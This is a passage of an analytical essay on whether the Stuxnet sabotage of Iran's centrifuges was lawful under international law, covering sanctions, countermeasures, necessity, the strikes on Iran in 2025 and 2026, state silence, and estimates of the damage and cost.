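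The Security Council's resolutions give little support to the idea that the Charter authorised Stuxnet, though Hollis suggested in Opinio Juris in 2011 that lawyers could debate the question. The Council imposed the sanctions under Article 41, which covers only measures that do not involve armed force. Article 41 also lets the Council order states to interrupt a country's communications, so it could have imposed some kind of cyber sanction, but none of the resolutions mentions one. Roscini cites an argument by the lawyer N. Jansen Calamita that states could not add measures of their own, because the Council reserved the power to extend the list for itself and its sanctions committee.

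The Security Council normally authorises force by permitting states to use "all necessary means", and it never did so for Iran. Russia stated at four meetings between July 2006 and March 2008 that the resolutions did not permit force, and Tanzania, Argentina, Nigeria and Mexico made similar statements.

The Tallinn experts gave an example that closely resembles Iran. They wrote that if a state is developing nuclear weapons, ignores the Security Council's demands and withstands sanctions, the Council could authorise cyber operations to disrupt the programme. Sabotage like Stuxnet could therefore have been lawful, but the attackers needed the Council's authorisation, which they never sought and which Russia would surely have vetoed.

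The dates also weaken any defence based on the Security Council's resolutions. Stuxnet's control servers were registered in November 2005, eight months before the Council first demanded that Iran halt uranium enrichment, so enforcing its demands can hardly have been the original purpose. The Council adopted resolution 1929 only about a week before the worm was discovered.

### Countermeasures

Countermeasures may not involve force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, included this limit in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and Brazil has repeated it in a statement on cyber operations that NATO CCDCOE reproduces. If Stuxnet was a use of force, it therefore cannot be excused as a countermeasure. The excuse remains relevant for those who, like Kliem, think Stuxnet was not a use of force.

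The attackers would first have to show that Iran had broken the law. Iran promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons when it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1970, but Roscini found no conclusive evidence that it had broken that promise. Iran had, however, failed to meet some of its duties to inspectors and was certainly defying the Security Council.

Only an injured state is clearly entitled to take countermeasures, though, and it is not obvious that Iran had injured the United States or Israel in the legal sense. When a state breaks a multilateral treaty, another party counts as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position on keeping the treaty in future. Disarmament treaties are a standard example of the second kind of breach, because each state gives up weapons on condition that the others do. Roscini replies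 that the NPT imposes unequal obligations. The United States, as one of five recognised nuclear powers, never promised to do without nuclear weapons, so a breach by Iran would not affect any such promise.

That reply works well against the United States but less well against Iran's neighbours. Saudi Arabia and Turkey promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and either might reconsider if Iran broke the same promise. Israel never joined the treaty, so it made no such promise. The United States and Israel, the states suspected of the sabotage, therefore had a weaker claim than several states that had nothing to do with it.

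All UN members have a legal interest in Iran's compliance with the Council's decisions, but Roscini thinks that no state was specially affected by its defiance. Israel could reasonably disagree, since Iranian leaders had threatened it by name. Roscini's stronger argument is that once the Council has imposed sanctions, there are good grounds for saying that states without an injury of their own should leave enforcement to the Council.

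Stuxnet comes closer to meeting some of the remaining conditions. A countermeasure must be proportionate and directed at the state that broke the law, and Roscini calls Stuxnet a good example of a customised operation because it did little harm to other computers. But except in urgent cases, a state must also announce its countermeasures in advance and offer to negotiate. The attackers did neither, though Roscini concedes that full notice would be unrealistic because the target would strengthen its defences. The effects should also be as reversible as possible, so that the target can return to normal once it complies, but Iran could only replace cracked rotors, not repair them.

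### Necessity

A state pleads necessity when it admits breaking an obligation but says it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the plea fails if the state contributed to the situation. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it. Lawyers widely regard the prohibition of force as peremptory, so necessity, like countermeasures, could excuse Stuxnet only if it was not a use of force.

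Necessity would appeal to a defender of Stuxnet mainly because its idea of imminence is more flexible than that of self-defence. In 1997 Hungary argued that necessity excused it for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube. The ICJ accepted that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to come about, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The same objections apply to Stuxnet. An Iranian bomb was only a possibility in 2007, and the UN Security Council was still tightening sanctions.

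There is also a looser, political kind of necessity. Terry Gill, another of the Tallinn experts, observes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that other states sometimes tolerate force that has no clear legal basis, such as the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999. Such tolerance does not make the force lawful. Gill says that in these cases there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the states involved used no more force than the emergency required. Stuxnet fits the second description much better than the first, because talks on a diplomatic solution were going on when the worm came to light.

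Moral defenders of prevention argue that sabotage does less harm than bombing, and this could also be a reason for the law to treat it more leniently. Roscini considers a version of this argument drawn from Romana Sadurska, who wrote in 1988 that states treat threats of force more leniently than force itself. The ICJ undermined the comparison in 1996 when it held that threatening force is illegal wherever using it would be. Roscini accepts that the law might one day allow cyber operations as a substitute for violence, but he finds no such rule at present.

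### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

States have said far more about open attacks on nuclear sites than about Stuxnet, and their reactions to those attacks are the best evidence of whether the law permits preventive force. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter.

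The American view of the raid on Iraq makes Stuxnet harder to defend. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* recalls that Washington saw no evidence that Iraq had attacked or was planning to attack, and held that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. Natanz did not give Iran even that capacity in 2007.

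Israel bombed another suspected reactor in 2007, at Al Kibar in Syria, after a cyberattack disabled Syrian radar. This raid drew little protest. Israel kept quiet about it, and Syria did not want to discuss a reactor it had never declared. Gill warns against reading the silence as approval, because customary law changes only when states accept a practice as law, and nobody claimed at the time that the law allowed the attack.

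### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, military leaders and nuclear scientists. According to the IAEA, the attack destroyed the above-ground pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's electricity supply. On 22 June American aircraft dropped bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a submarine fired missiles at the nuclear site at Isfahan. At Natanz the United States was trying to reach the main centrifuge halls, which are underground.

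Israel told the Security Council that it had faced imminent attack and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The phrase resembles the Tallinn test, but the experts had in mind the last chance to defend against an attack that the enemy was committed to launching, not the last chance to keep the enemy from getting a weapon. Three months earlier, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. American agencies had reached a similar conclusion in 2007.

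The United States claimed collective self-defence of Israel in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). It said its objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity, and argued that peaceful measures had failed and that it was unsafe to assume that Iran would not use a nuclear device. But it also described Israel's attack as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict, and cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024. Iran replied in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that the claim was "legally unfounded" and that the attack was an act of aggression.

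Other states gave the attackers little legal support. At the Council's meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly backed the American strikes, while Russia, China, Pakistan, Algeria and others questioned or rejected their legality. Cohen and Shany describe a more divided reaction to Israel's first attack. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned it, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. That reaffirmation did not amount to agreeing that Israel had used the right lawfully, but it was far more supportive of Israel than resolution 487 was.

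Most of the scholars who commented were critical. Middle East Eye reported that Marko Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal", and a group of international lawyers called it aggression in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog. Gill thought the strikes were much closer to preventive war than to self-defence. He pointed out that negotiations were still going on and that Iran showed no open sign of preparing a nuclear attack.

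The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Lewis and Zengerle of Reuters reported that the first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the country's leadership. American aims now extended well beyond the nuclear programme to Iran's missiles and navy. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations again claimed self-defence and called the war the "latest stage" of an ongoing conflict. Iran called the attack aggression and invoked Article 51 to justify its own response, according to L'Orient Today.

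In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, set out the American case at greater length. He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", because the conflict of June 2025 had never ended and the law did not require a new justification for each attack. Israel seems to have made a similar case. An analysis in Just Security reconstructs it as a claim that Iran's earlier attack was continuing and that Israel again had a last window of opportunity to act.

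The *Just Security* critique of Rubinstein's statement seriously weakens this argument. President Trump had announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025. The capture of a single soldier can also be enough to create an armed conflict, so the existence of a conflict cannot by itself show that a later attack is defensive. It also does not settle who attacked first, and Iran's missile barrages of 2024 had both followed Israeli attacks. Some academics defend the strikes. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) argues that they were lawful, though it accepts that a large segment of international lawyers disagrees.

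### Whether the law on prevention has moved

One passage in the American statement would do much to excuse Stuxnet if states accepted it. Rubinstein wrote that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from a nuclear attack by a state like Iran would come before that state obtains the weapon. The United States took nearly the opposite view of Osirak. But Rubinstein made the point in a footnote, and his main argument does not depend on it.

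The United States and Israel claimed to be already under attack, which suggests that prevention is still not a respectable legal argument, even for a government that practises it. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that when a state defends a doubtful act by appealing to a recognised exception, it confirms the rule instead of weakening it. The American and Israeli appeal to self-defence has much the same effect. Because the prohibition of force is a peremptory norm, Gill adds, nearly every state would have to accept a new exception, and the reactions in 2025 fell far short of that.

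States now respond differently when one of them breaks the rule. In 1981 the United States, Israel's closest ally, joined in condemning it. In 2025 and 2026 the United States took part in the bombing, and it could veto any resolution against either country. If more governments come to treat such strikes as normal, the law may eventually change to permit them. That would still not excuse Stuxnet, because lawyers judge a state's conduct by the law in force when it acted.

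## Secrecy, denial and the silence of states

The rules on force between states change mainly through what governments do in public and how other governments respond. Lawyers had argued for years about whether code that breaks machines counts as force, and Stuxnet was a real case that could have set an important precedent. But no government has admitted the operation, and Iran never formally claimed to be the victim of an armed attack, so Stuxnet has done very little to settle the law.

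### How practice becomes law

According to the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule of custom needs a general practice and the acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Diplomatic immunity is custom because governments refrain from arresting foreign diplomats in the belief that the law forbids it. Governments also routinely send condolences when a foreign leader dies, but this is only a courtesy because nobody thinks the law requires it.

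A practice must be widespread and consistent to count as general, so one operation cannot create a rule by itself, though it can help start one if other states treat it as an example. Governments' statements also count as practice, including protests and legal arguments before the Security Council. Silence may amount to acceptance, but only if the silent states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission also doubts that confidential conduct can contribute to custom until somebody reveals it.

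Similar evidence bears on the meaning of the UN Charter. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take account of later practice that shows the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. If states had openly said whether Stuxnet was a use of force, lawyers could cite those statements when interpreting Article 2(4).

Lawyers still cite the dispute over Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak because Israel and the members of the Security Council each stated a legal position. They can't cite Stuxnet in the same way as evidence of what the United States or Israel thinks the law allows. The worm depended on surprise and would have needed secrecy even if it was lawful, so the secrecy doesn't show that the attackers believed they were breaking the law.

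Government lawyers may well have written opinions on the operation, but secret opinions cannot help form customary international law. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told the Senate that the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. Other states could hardly adopt criteria they could not read, and Rogers expected them to apply different definitions of force.

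### What Iran said

On 29 November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that saboteurs had "succeeded in creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges" with software in electronic parts. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict from 1986 to 2012, describes the statement as an attempt to play down the damage, but also as unusual for a government that normally revealed little about its nuclear programme. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, blamed Westerners that same month. Iran thus acknowledged sabotage, but as Foltz points out, it denied any significant damage and never claimed to have suffered an armed attack.

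This frustrated Gary Brown, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. In his 2011 article *Why Iran Didn't Admit Stuxnet Was an Attack*, which Carpenter and Grufman quote, he called Iran's attitude a "non-position". Lawyers finally had "a well-documented, unambiguous cyber attack to dissect", he wrote, but governments barely discussed it because Iran had "passed up its opportunity to complain of an unjustified attack".

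Brown's complaint is fair but incomplete. A formal Iranian protest would have forced other governments either to answer it or to ignore it openly. But the United States had at least as much to say and could have started the same discussion at any time.

### What the suspected attackers said

*Cone of Silence Surrounds U.S. Cyberwarfare* (Stars and Stripes, October 2011) contrasted Stuxnet with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Officials in Washington began describing the raid's tactics to reporters within hours of his burial at sea. More than a year after Stuxnet came to light, military and civilian leaders still refused to confirm or deny American involvement.

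Officials did drop hints. Brown spoke about the worm at Georgetown University in March 2012, after a reporter suggested that it might have damaged systems outside Iran. According to Breaking Defense's *Cyber Command Lawyer Praises Stuxnet, Disses Chinese Cyber Stance* (2012), he replied that "it looked like lawyers had been involved", because the worm did no damage until it found conditions that existed only in Iran. He also mentioned its expiry date. These remarks come close to a legal defence of the sabotage, since sparing bystanders is one of an attacker's main duties in war. But Brown spoke as if he were assessing someone else's work, so his remarks did not commit the United States to anything.

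Hints also came from Israel and from retired Americans, such as the film shown at the Israeli military chief's farewell party and Michael Hayden's remark about crossing the Rubicon. These help historians work out who was behind Stuxnet, but they too are almost useless to a lawyer who wants to know what either government believes the law permits.

The closest thing to an official American view of such operations is Koh's speech of September 2012, given a few months after Sanger published his account of Olympic Games. Koh gave three examples of operations that would count as force: triggering a meltdown at a nuclear plant, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a collection of national statements, reproduces the passage. Koh did not mention centrifuges, although Natanz was the obvious real case. Because his examples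 were all hypothetical, he could explain the American test without applying it to an operation that his government reportedly ran.

### What other governments said

Other governments said little. Russia came closest to objecting. In January 2011 Dmitry Rogozin, its ambassador to NATO, asked the alliance to investigate the worm and warned that it could have caused another Chernobyl. Russian engineers were helping to start up Iran's reactor at Bushehr at the time, and his complaint was about safety. He did not argue that anyone had violated the UN Charter.

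Uncertainty about authorship made it easier for other states to stay out of the matter. The American analyst Martin Libicki, in *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace*, argues that a state which refuses to say what it has done gives other states a "fig leaf, however translucent". They can acknowledge the act when that suits them and otherwise pretend it never happened, even if nobody is fooled. His best example is Israel's nuclear arsenal. No serious analyst doubts that it exists, but because Israel has never announced it, neighbouring governments face less pressure from their own people to build one too. The ambiguity around Stuxnet had a similar effect after 2012. Most governments presumably believed Sanger's account, but none had to choose between criticising the United States and endorsing what it had done.

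### Must the victim complain?

Foltz argues that the victim's reaction should affect how lawyers classify a cyber operation, and that Schmitt's factors wrongly leave it out. He relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held that the victim of an armed attack "must form and declare the view that it has been so attacked".

The sentence supports a narrower point than the one Foltz draws from it. The Court was dealing with the American claim to be defending El Salvador. Requiring the victim to declare that it has been attacked prevents a powerful state from deciding this for itself and going to war in a weaker state's name. For Stuxnet, this means that no ally could have used force to defend Iran while Iran denied serious harm. It does not follow that a victim's silence makes an attack lawful or means that no attack took place.

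Foltz is more convincing when he treats the reaction as evidence. A government that calls the damage minor makes it harder for anyone else to call it grave, and gives other states a reason not to take a position. He thinks Iran's attitude made it easy for other states to "sidestep the issue".

### Approval, embarrassment or lack of proof

The silence would matter most for the law if it meant that states approved of the sabotage, a possibility Foltz raises. He thinks most governments would probably agree that Stuxnet was a use of force but may have hesitated to call it unlawful because it hit an illicit programme in a "pariah state". The attackers' aim was also consistent with several Security Council resolutions. He wonders whether the case marks the start of "tacitly condoned cyber vigilante-ism", though he allows that states may eventually condemn the attackers.

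Many Western governments were surely pleased that Iran's centrifuges were breaking, but that does not mean they accepted a legal rule permitting it. A government might welcome this operation and still want the method to remain illegal for everybody else. Foltz also writes that the worm promoted the Council's demands "without resorting to armed force", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that it was a use of force. If it was, states that had insisted the sanctions resolutions did not authorise force had already rejected the premise. The Commission's conditions also count against this reading. It is doubtful that the circumstances called on states other than Iran to react, since they had no injury of their own to protest and no official account of who had acted and why.

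Embarrassment is a more natural explanation for Iran's conduct. The worm had got into one of the country's most closely guarded plants, and the engineers there had apparently blamed themselves for the results. A formal complaint would also have required Iran to describe its losses, and the attackers would have learned what had worked.

But embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation, because Ahmadinejad confirmed that the sabotage had partly worked. A government that cared only about its reputation could have kept blaming poor parts or said nothing.

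Lack of proof explains other states' caution better than it explains Iran's. A state that publicly accuses the wrong country of using force may do itself serious damage. This reason for caution weakened from 2012 on, as evidence of the American role accumulated, but no government changed its position in response. Iran was willing to blame Westerners without proof, and it could have told the Security Council that an unidentified state had used force against it.

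Iran may also have wanted to leave the law vague so that it could carry out cyber operations of its own. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of American banks from late 2011 to 2013, alleging that they worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. A government that expects to carry out such operations has little interest in a strict rule against them. This is only an inference from the timing, and flooding a website is much milder than breaking centrifuges.

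### Silence as cooperation between enemies

Rivals can also keep a secret together because both fear what would happen if it came out. In *Secret Wars*, a 2018 book about covert military intervention, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that secrecy often serves to keep a conflict limited, though governments usually explain it as a way to surprise an enemy or avoid criticism at home. He adds that an enemy who discovers the operation may help to hide it.

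Carson argues that if an intervention becomes public, voters and hawkish politicians may demand retaliation, and a leader who does nothing looks weak. If it remains secret, or if officials refuse to acknowledge it, the leader can choose not to retaliate or can respond quietly. The victim's silence also shows the attacker that it would rather not escalate. Carson treats this as tacit cooperation because each side can see the other holding back, even though they never negotiate an agreement.

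His best-known example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over North Korea in planes with disguised markings. American intelligence found out, but Washington did not publicise it because an outraged public might have demanded a direct war with the Soviet Union. Moscow kept its pilots away from places where the Americans might capture them.

Carson's account fits some of what happened after Stuxnet. Ahmadinejad admitted enough to explain the trouble at Natanz but described it as too minor to require a response. The United States and Israel did not boast, which spared him a humiliation that might have forced him to respond. Some American officials suspected that the bank attacks were Iran's reply. If they were, Iran also retaliated deniably, and the exchange never became an open war.

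The idea that Iran helped to hide the operation does not fit the earlier years, because Iran had not yet noticed it. Once security companies were publishing the worm's code in mid-2010, the two sides could no longer keep it secret and could only decline to acknowledge it. Carson's theory covers such open secrets, but they leave leaders more exposed than real secrets do. The public evidence also does not show whether Iran was acting out of restraint or embarrassment, because either would lead it to play down the damage. Records of private messages between Tehran and Washington might settle the question, but none have become public.

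Most plausibly, Iran had several reasons for saying little, and they reinforced each other. The exact mixture matters less for the law than for history, because a government that keeps quiet to save face or avoid a war has not accepted that the other side acted lawfully. Of these explanations, only tacit approval could contribute to a new rule, and it has the weakest support.

### Eleven later incidents

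Few governments wanted to defend Iran, but later incidents suggest that this did not make Stuxnet a special case. In 2018 the Israeli lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany published a study of eleven cyber operations that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013. To find out whether states accept the Manual's rules in practice, they examined how the governments involved responded and whether those governments relied on international law.

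Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. They described a "policy of silence and ambiguity", in which governments avoid stating legal views that might later restrict their own operations. More hopefully, they found that states increasingly need to respond to cyberattacks together, which may make them look more favourably on a common set of rules.

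Governments found ways to respond other than arguing about the Charter. After the attacks on its banks, the United States asked other countries to help stop the traffic, and in March 2016 the Justice Department announced charges against the seven Iranians, including one accused of breaking into the control system of a small dam in New York State. A prosecutor said that these were "no ordinary crimes, but calculated attacks" by groups tied to the Revolutionary Guards. The attorney general spoke of sabotage, and the head of the FBI predicted that naming the culprits would change their behaviour. But the case went ahead under American criminal law, which does not require anyone to decide whether a state has used force.

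Silence of this kind is not always evasive. Flooding a bank's website breaks nothing, so American lawyers may have said nothing about force because they thought there had been none. Such cases are therefore weak evidence of how states would classify an operation that destroys equipment. Stuxnet remains a better test, but no state officially classified it.

### What has changed since 2018

The study is now eight years old, and states have become more willing to discuss the law in general terms. At first, private organisations filled much of the gap. *Entering the Third Decade of Cyber Threats*, from the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes how technology companies worked with governments and researchers on non-binding norms, through initiatives such as the Paris Call and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, while influential states stayed silent or ambiguous.

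Governments then began to publish their own positions. In the statements that CCDCOE collects, Germany expressly adopts the Manual's test of scale and effects for the use of force. The Netherlands endorses the Manual's list of further factors as indications rather than binding criteria. Australia, Canada, Estonia, Italy and Romania all compare a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force. Efrony and Shany's doubt that states would accept the Manual is now much less justified for this rule.

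These statements are good evidence of *opinio juris* on the test, but they leave open which real operations meet it. Canada and Italy say they will decide case by case, and Germany says the vast majority of malicious cyber operations are not uses of force.

In 2021, Brazil said that, as was generally understood, no state had yet claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on force. That was the last clear official statement on the question. Governments have since protested in other ways. Albania, for example, broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022 over a cyberattack on its government's systems. That is a severe step, but any state may take it without first showing that another has used force.

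Brazil urged caution in comparing cyber operations with physical attacks because there was no precedent, and it recommended that states jointly update their understanding of force and aggression. Supporters of the *Tallinn Manual* can rightly reply that Article 2(4) already covers every kind of weapon, so applying the prohibition to code requires no new custom. But Brazil's caution makes sense for the harder question of how much damage amounts to a use of force, because no government has yet answered it for a real cyber operation.

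## How much the sabotage delayed Iran and what it cost

Even if governments agreed on how much damage amounts to force, they would still have to establish how much Stuxnet caused. Neither Iran nor the attackers have ever published an account of the damage, so outside analysts have relied on the quarterly reports of the IAEA, whose inspectors recorded which cascades were running but not why the others had stopped. Estimates of the delay range from none to more than five years, partly because analysts measure different things.

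### What the inspectors counted

By late 2009 Iran had filled or nearly filled three modules at Natanz: A24, A26 and A28. A full module held 18 cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges. The inspectors noted whether Iran was feeding uranium gas into each cascade or keeping it under vacuum, which usually meant the centrifuges were spinning empty. Albright and colleagues compiled these counts in December 2010 and found the clearest signs of trouble in A26.

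| Module A26 | Cascades fed with gas | Under vacuum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The number of working cascades had already halved by November. By the end of January, Iran had disconnected the 1,804 centrifuges in 11 cascades. It had also emptied one cascade in A28 and was emptying another. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, which implied that those machines had broken. The estimate is well below 1,804, presumably because a disconnected cascade can still contain working machines.

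A thousand failures is high even for the fragile IR-1. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year. On 2 November 2009 Iran was running 5,904 centrifuges in 36 cascades, so at that rate about 150 would have failed over the next three months. Even if the estimate of a thousand is a few hundred too high, Iran lost several times as many centrifuges as it normally would have.

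Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the losses in A26, but the evidence is circumstantial. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had made or assembled the A26 machines badly, which is possible but doesn't explain why they ran well at first and then failed together. The timing fits the worm better, since on 22 June 2009 the attackers finished the first known version that changed rotor speeds. However, 17 or 18 of the 18 cascades in A24 kept enriching uranium throughout. Iran may have replaced broken machines there faster, or A24 may have used frequency converters that the worm did not recognise.

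### Why production did not fall

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), however, Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, re-examined the inspectors' records and called the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance improved every year, including while the worm was thought to be damaging it. She allowed that growth might have been faster without the worm, but wrote that "it is evident that there was no setback during that period".

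The table suggests how Iran could have lost a thousand centrifuges without producing less enriched uranium. Six cascades in A26 were enriching both before and after the losses, so the 11 that Iran disconnected were most likely among the 12 that had been spinning empty in November. Breaking an empty centrifuge does not reduce current output. Iran had plenty of centrifuges but could not keep enough of them running. In A28, it had installed or was installing another 17 cascades, nearly 2,800 machines, but had not started them.

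Monthly production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, as Albright and colleagues acknowledged, and then held steady for months. But Iran had to feed in more gas to get the same output, so the plant was becoming less efficient. Albright's team did not know whether Stuxnet was responsible. The centrifuges performed even worse in the year to October 2011, after the worm had become public, which suggests that the IR-1 could perform badly without sabotage.

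The institute that produced the estimate of 1,000 machines soon took a view of production close to Barzashka's. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the institute's analysts in February 2011 called the effect of the attack "significant" because it had rattled the Iranians, delayed the plant's expansion and used up replacement machines. But they wrote that it did not stop the programme "or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new centrifuges arriving to replace the broken ones, despite sanctions on nuclear equipment.

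Replacing the broken centrifuges could have mattered more than the breakage itself if Iran was running out of material to build them. According to Iran Times, the institute thought Iran might have enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. About 9,000 were already in place, routine breakage had consumed an estimated 1,000 and Stuxnet another 1,000, which would leave enough for between 1,000 and 4,000 more. Any shortage did not stop Iran for long. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the number of operating centrifuges kept growing until Iran agreed to a partial freeze in November 2013. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

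The American political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He wrote, in a line quoted by the Cato Institute, that at best "Stuxnet thus produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Lindsay wanted to test the popular theory that computer attacks are cheap and favour weak states over strong ones. He thought Stuxnet was evidence against it, since two of the world's most capable intelligence powers had needed a very complex operation to get a marginal result.

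### From broken machines to a bomb

Estimates of the delay range from fewer than three months to five years or more. Kaspersky Lab, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, suggested that Stuxnet may have set back Iran's progress towards a weapon "by five years or more". Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Mossad, said in January 2011 that technical difficulties could delay an Iranian bomb until 2015. Sanger reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. The Cornell scholar Rebecca Slayton put it at fewer than three months and, in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), called the operation "relatively ineffective".

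Time to a weapon is the hardest of these measures to estimate, because it also depends on how much enriched uranium Iran has stored, whether it can build a warhead and whether it decides to. An attack on centrifuges can delay only the supply of enriched uranium, and that delay can be estimated.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. The work needed to turn a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste is

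P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, reported that Iran was using 5,860 centrifuges to make about 150 kilograms of 3.5 per cent enriched uranium a month. That weight is for uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium, so the uranium alone came to about 101 kilograms. If the waste still contained 0.4 per cent uranium-235, which is an assumption, each kilogram of product took about 3.6 units of work. The plant was then doing about 4,400 units a year, or roughly three-quarters of a unit per machine. A thousand machines would have done about 750.

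The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making that from natural uranium takes about 4,700 units by the same formula. Losing a thousand centrifuges for a full year therefore deprived Iran of about 16 per cent of the work for one bomb, which the 5,860 machines could make up in two months. Iran had spare machines, so the real loss may have been smaller.

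This is close to Slayton's figure. The delay could have been longer if the worm also kept Iran from starting centrifuges it had already installed. About 30 cascades stood idle or empty in A26 and A28 in 2010. If Stuxnet was to blame for all of them, and they would otherwise have run for a year, the loss would be about 3,700 units, or ten months of the plant's output. This assumption is generous, because nobody has shown that the worm was why A28 stood unused. To lose 18 months of output, Iran would have had to lose a year's work from about 8,800 centrifuges, slightly more than it had installed at the 2009 peak. The official estimate makes sense only if Iran would otherwise have expanded the plant considerably or run it much better. A five-year delay is not credible on any of these figures.

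A delay of a few months could still be valuable if something important happened during it. The delay may have helped to dissuade Israel from bombing Natanz. This could have worked even if Iran lost little enrichment, as long as Israeli leaders believed it had lost a lot. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *The troubling Stuxnet effect* makes a weaker argument, that the worm helped to delay enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear deal. This is doubtful because the interim agreement came more than three years after the worm's discovery, when Iran had far more enriched uranium than before.

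### What the attackers paid

The most often cited figure for Stuxnet's cost is $300 million, which the Bush administration reportedly authorised for "joint covert projects" against Iran's nuclear programme. Lindsay used it in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello in the journal *International Security*. The figure could be too high, because some of the money may have gone to operations other than Stuxnet. It could also be too low because, as Lindsay points out, it leaves out the staff, equipment and experience that the NSA, the CIA and Mossad already had.

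In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton puts the attackers' costs at probably hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at only tens of millions. She describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates and says she made them largely to show how uncertain they are. For example, attackers rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost.

Most of the money, in her account, went on intelligence. A hacker who can break into a computer that controls a centrifuge may still not know how to damage the centrifuge unnoticed. For that, the attackers needed details such as how Iranian engineers set and controlled the gas pressure, which people tend to tell one another rather than store on a computer. They needed spies on the ground to collect these details and nuclear engineers to interpret them. They also had to rehearse the attack, and Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011)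 reported in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* that Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, had served as a testing ground for two years.

A much larger figure appeared in 2024, when *de Volkskrant* reported that Stuxnet had cost a billion dollars or more to develop. Specialists were sceptical. Costin Raiu, a former research director at Kaspersky, estimated $20 million, according to a reader's comment on Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet*. The two figures probably cover different things. Symantec estimated that five to ten programmers worked for six months, which is at most five person-years, so $20 million seems ample for the code and some testing. A billion is plausible only for a whole campaign of espionage and sabotage, and nobody has published a breakdown to support that figure.

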